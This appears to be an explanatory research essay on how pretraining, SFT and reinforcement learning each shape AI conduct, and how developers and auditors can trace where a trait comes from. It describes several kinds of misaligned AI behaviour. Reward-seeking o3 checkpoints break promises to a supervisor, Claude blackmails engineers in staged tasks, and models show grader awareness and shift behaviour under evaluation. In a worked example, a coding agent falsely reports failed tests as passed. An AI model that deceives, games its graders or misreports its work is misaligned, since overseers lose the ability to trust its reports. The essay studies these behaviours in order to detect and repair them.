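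### Shaping what models read about AI

If pretraining sets conduct, developers should control what the pretraining data contains about AI, and good behaviour after post-training may only hide a disposition that remains. That disposition would then show in situations that post-training didn't cover, as Anthropic thinks happened when Claude blackmailed engineers in staged agent tasks. Some evidence supports this view. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs changed a small model's choices more than ordinary post-training did, and studies of model weights suggest that safety training can bypass an ability without removing it.

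There is also evidence against it. In the dispatcher experiment, a small set of conflicting SFT examples outweighed the documents, and OpenAI found little effect on agent tasks after reinforcement learning. Lambert also describes Open Character Training, a 2025 study that used DPO and SFT to give models chosen personalities. Different starting models ended up with similar personas, but at least one was already a chat model, so the result is weaker evidence about pretraining than if all had been base models.

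A developer who is unsure of the benefit can add such documents in midtraining, where they worked nearly as well as documents spread through all of pretraining. That avoids repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

### Graders and what they reward

If reward-based training determines how an assistant behaves, the danger is that graders may reward something other than what developers want. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton raised this worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) paraphrases them as arguing that training gives a model an incentive to score highly rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

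The best evidence for this comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, meaning whatever process scores its output. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

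Researchers took one checkpoint from early in the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and one from late in it. They trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

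| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Late in training, the belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of 68. The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership rose during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. This difference makes it less likely that the late checkpoint simply responded more to documents of any kind.

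These checkpoints came from a capabilities training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Rewards may not have this effect in every training recipe, since Gemini's reinforcement learning did not noticeably increase cheating on a coding task.

A further objection is that even if developers close loopholes and build better graders, a model that correctly predicts a good grader's judgements earns full reward, so training never penalises its motive. Punishing a bad act may only teach the model what graders reward in that setting. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the host sums up Christiano as believing that such repairs should help for the next few generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

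Documents alone reduced how often the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise from 87% to 9%, so what a model reads about graders may matter more after heavy reinforcement learning. A developer could use this by adding documents in which graders reward honesty. The model's honesty would then depend on it still believing those documents and expecting to be graded.

### The growing weight of reinforcement learning

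In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November 2026, Lambert (2026) showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. In the estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. If the projections for the later quarters are right, post-training will go from using a thirteenth as much computing power as pretraining to nearly eight times as much.

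Much of that computation runs the model without changing it. Lambert lists long contexts, language models that grade the answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and tasks that take hours. In a chart of a million attempts from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, software engineering attempts took a median of 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for maths and science.

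Each attempt also provides little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a pass or fail gives at most one bit, and that an attempt at the hardest tasks may use more than a million output tokens. It estimates that a token of such training yields about a millionth as much information as a token of pretraining. A million attempts marked only pass or fail would provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

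A training stage that supplies little information can still change behaviour considerably, since selecting even a one-in-a-million behaviour takes only about 20 bits. Neither a stage's share of computation nor the number of bits it supplies measures how much it shapes behaviour.

Models with similar pretraining and different post-training are more informative. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used such models to argue against limiting AI development by pretraining loss alone. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning evidently added a lot of ability, though these scores do not measure honesty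 or refusal.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. But he divides training into only pretraining and reinforcement learning, with no separate stage for SFT, so his description cannot establish whether SFT or reinforcement learning teaches this conduct.

Pretraining is also improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Base models can improve faster than before even as pretraining's share of computation falls.

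Findings from models with light reinforcement learning will probably hold longest for behaviour that the rewarded tasks rarely involve. They are most likely to fail in agent work, where attempts are long and a lie or a shortcut can raise the score. They may also fail for refusal, since longer reinforcement learning greatly changed how often Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model refused, even though the training prompts had no safety category.

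SFT and reinforcement learning are also becoming harder to separate. In a recipe that Lambert traces to the 2026 model MiMo-V2-Flash, developers train a shared SFT model, turn copies of it into specialists with further SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil the specialists into one final model. This last stage trains the final model to match the specialists, which learned partly from rewards. Lambert says that DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models use the same approach.

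### Testing and disclosure at each stage

Whichever view is right, developers need to be able to find out when in training a behaviour appeared. The simplest way is to run the same safety tests on every checkpoint. Testing only the final model can miss a trait that appeared halfway through reinforcement learning and that later safety training hid. OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on o3 is one example. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's checks during training. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 produced speculation about what a grader would look for, and a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

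Developers should also keep the SFT-only model. Google DeepMind trained SFT-only versions of two Gemini models for its comparison. When a recipe already produces an SFT model along the way, keeping it requires only storage, about 200 gigabytes for 100 billion weights at 16 bits each. With the specialist recipe, a developer would have to keep the shared SFT model and every teacher, since the final model has no single predecessor.

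A record of which model wrote each training answer would make it possible to trace behaviour that a student model inherits from its teacher. The record should include the teacher's exact checkpoint, any system prompt it had, and any filter that removed answers, because each can change what the student learns. The Allen Institute for AI names the models that wrote answers for Olmo 3.

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests and risks, should include stage ablations, which are results from versions of the model with a training stage left out or changed. The Olmo 3 report includes several, and Google DeepMind published its Gemini comparison as a research post. A useful entry would give scores on the same tests for the prompted base model, the SFT model and the final model. It would also state how much scores vary between repeated runs, which readers need to know to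 tell a stage's effect from chance.

### What an auditor can learn from a final model

An outside auditor with access only to the finished assistant can measure its behaviour and compare it with a published specification, if one exists. Lambert distinguishes OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes intended behaviour and so allows this check, from Anthropic's constitution of 2022, whose principles were used in training. He adds that outsiders cannot see how much effort a company puts into making its models follow its own document.

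Good behaviour on tests is weak evidence of a model's motives. If an aligned model and a reward-seeking one would each pass 99% of the tests, a thousand results would not help us tell them apart. Models can also notice when they are being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

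A model's outputs sometimes reveal part of its training data. A researcher extracted long passages of the soul document from Claude before Anthropic confirmed that the document existed. The extraction showed that the text had influenced training, but outsiders learned only from Anthropic that it had been used in supervised training.

An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can learn more. The contrastive test uses two copies of the final model and needs no earlier checkpoint. In their main experiments, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned each copy on about 20 million tokens of documents. They used documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a trap. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference this way and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

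Such a test could show that a final model follows its grader, but showing that reinforcement learning caused this would also require running the test on a checkpoint from before that stage. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes placing third-party auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders cannot access. To trace where a behaviour came from, those auditors would need earlier checkpoints and the data records as well as the newest model.

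### Tracing a harmful trait

Suppose a team finds that its coding agent, after reinforcement learning, sometimes reports that a program passed its tests when the program failed them. The agent does this in 12% of 1,000 staged tasks, with a margin of error of 2 points. The team kept its checkpoints, and the SFT model does this in only 3% of the tasks.

Reinforcement learning can increase false reports without making the agent less honest, because the agent can lie about a failed test only if it gets far enough to run one. Suppose the SFT model gets that far in 20% of tasks and lies in 15% of those, or 3% of all tasks. If the final model gets that far in 80% of tasks and also lies in 15% of those, it lies in 12% of all tasks. False reports would have quadrupled, but the team should look for the cause of the lying in earlier stages before blaming the rewards.

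If the rate among those cases did rise, say from 4% to 15%, the team still couldn't rule out SFT, because the SFT answers may have supplied a tendency that the rewards then strengthened. The team would need three more training runs from the same base model. One keeps the SFT answers and fixes the rewards, for example by penalising false reports. Another keeps the rewards but replaces the SFT answers with a different teacher's answers to the same prompts. The last makes both changes. The table shows what each pattern of results would imply.

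| Lying with repaired rewards only | Lying with new SFT answers only | Lying with both changes | Where to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | The rewards, which produce lying after either set of SFT answers |
| High | Low | Low | The SFT answers and the teacher that wrote them |
| Low | Low | Low | Either one, since lying needs both the old answers and the old rewards |
| High | High | Low | Both, since either one is enough to produce lying |
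| High | High | High | The base model, the prompts, or a reward the team has overlooked |

If either change alone stops the lying, the team might make only the easier one. Making both would be safer, because future tasks could have the same flaw in their rewards and bring the lying back.

If the SFT answers are at fault, the team should ask how the teacher acquired the trait. It can have the teacher's SFT checkpoint answer the same prompts and train another student on the results. If the new student is honest, the teacher probably acquired the trait in later training. A dishonest student would mean the trait probably came from the teacher's SFT data or something earlier, in which case repairing the current rewards would not prevent the next teacher from passing it on.

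If lying stays high in all three runs, the team could repeat the original post-training on a base model whose midtraining included documents about AIs that report failures honestly. A large drop would show that midtraining can fix the problem, though not that pretraining caused it. If lying did not drop, the next things to vary would be the prompts and the remaining rewards.

Full runs of this kind are expensive, but stored checkpoints show when the lying began, so the comparison runs can be shorter. If it began a third of the way through reinforcement learning, they can stop soon after that point. The team should repeat at least one of them, because the 2-point margin accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs.

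After the repair, the team should give two copies of the new model documents that make opposite claims about what graders reward, then test both copies again. If the copy told that graders reward only finished tasks starts lying again, the repair has changed the model's predictions about graders, and the model may still lie whenever it predicts that lying will be rewarded.
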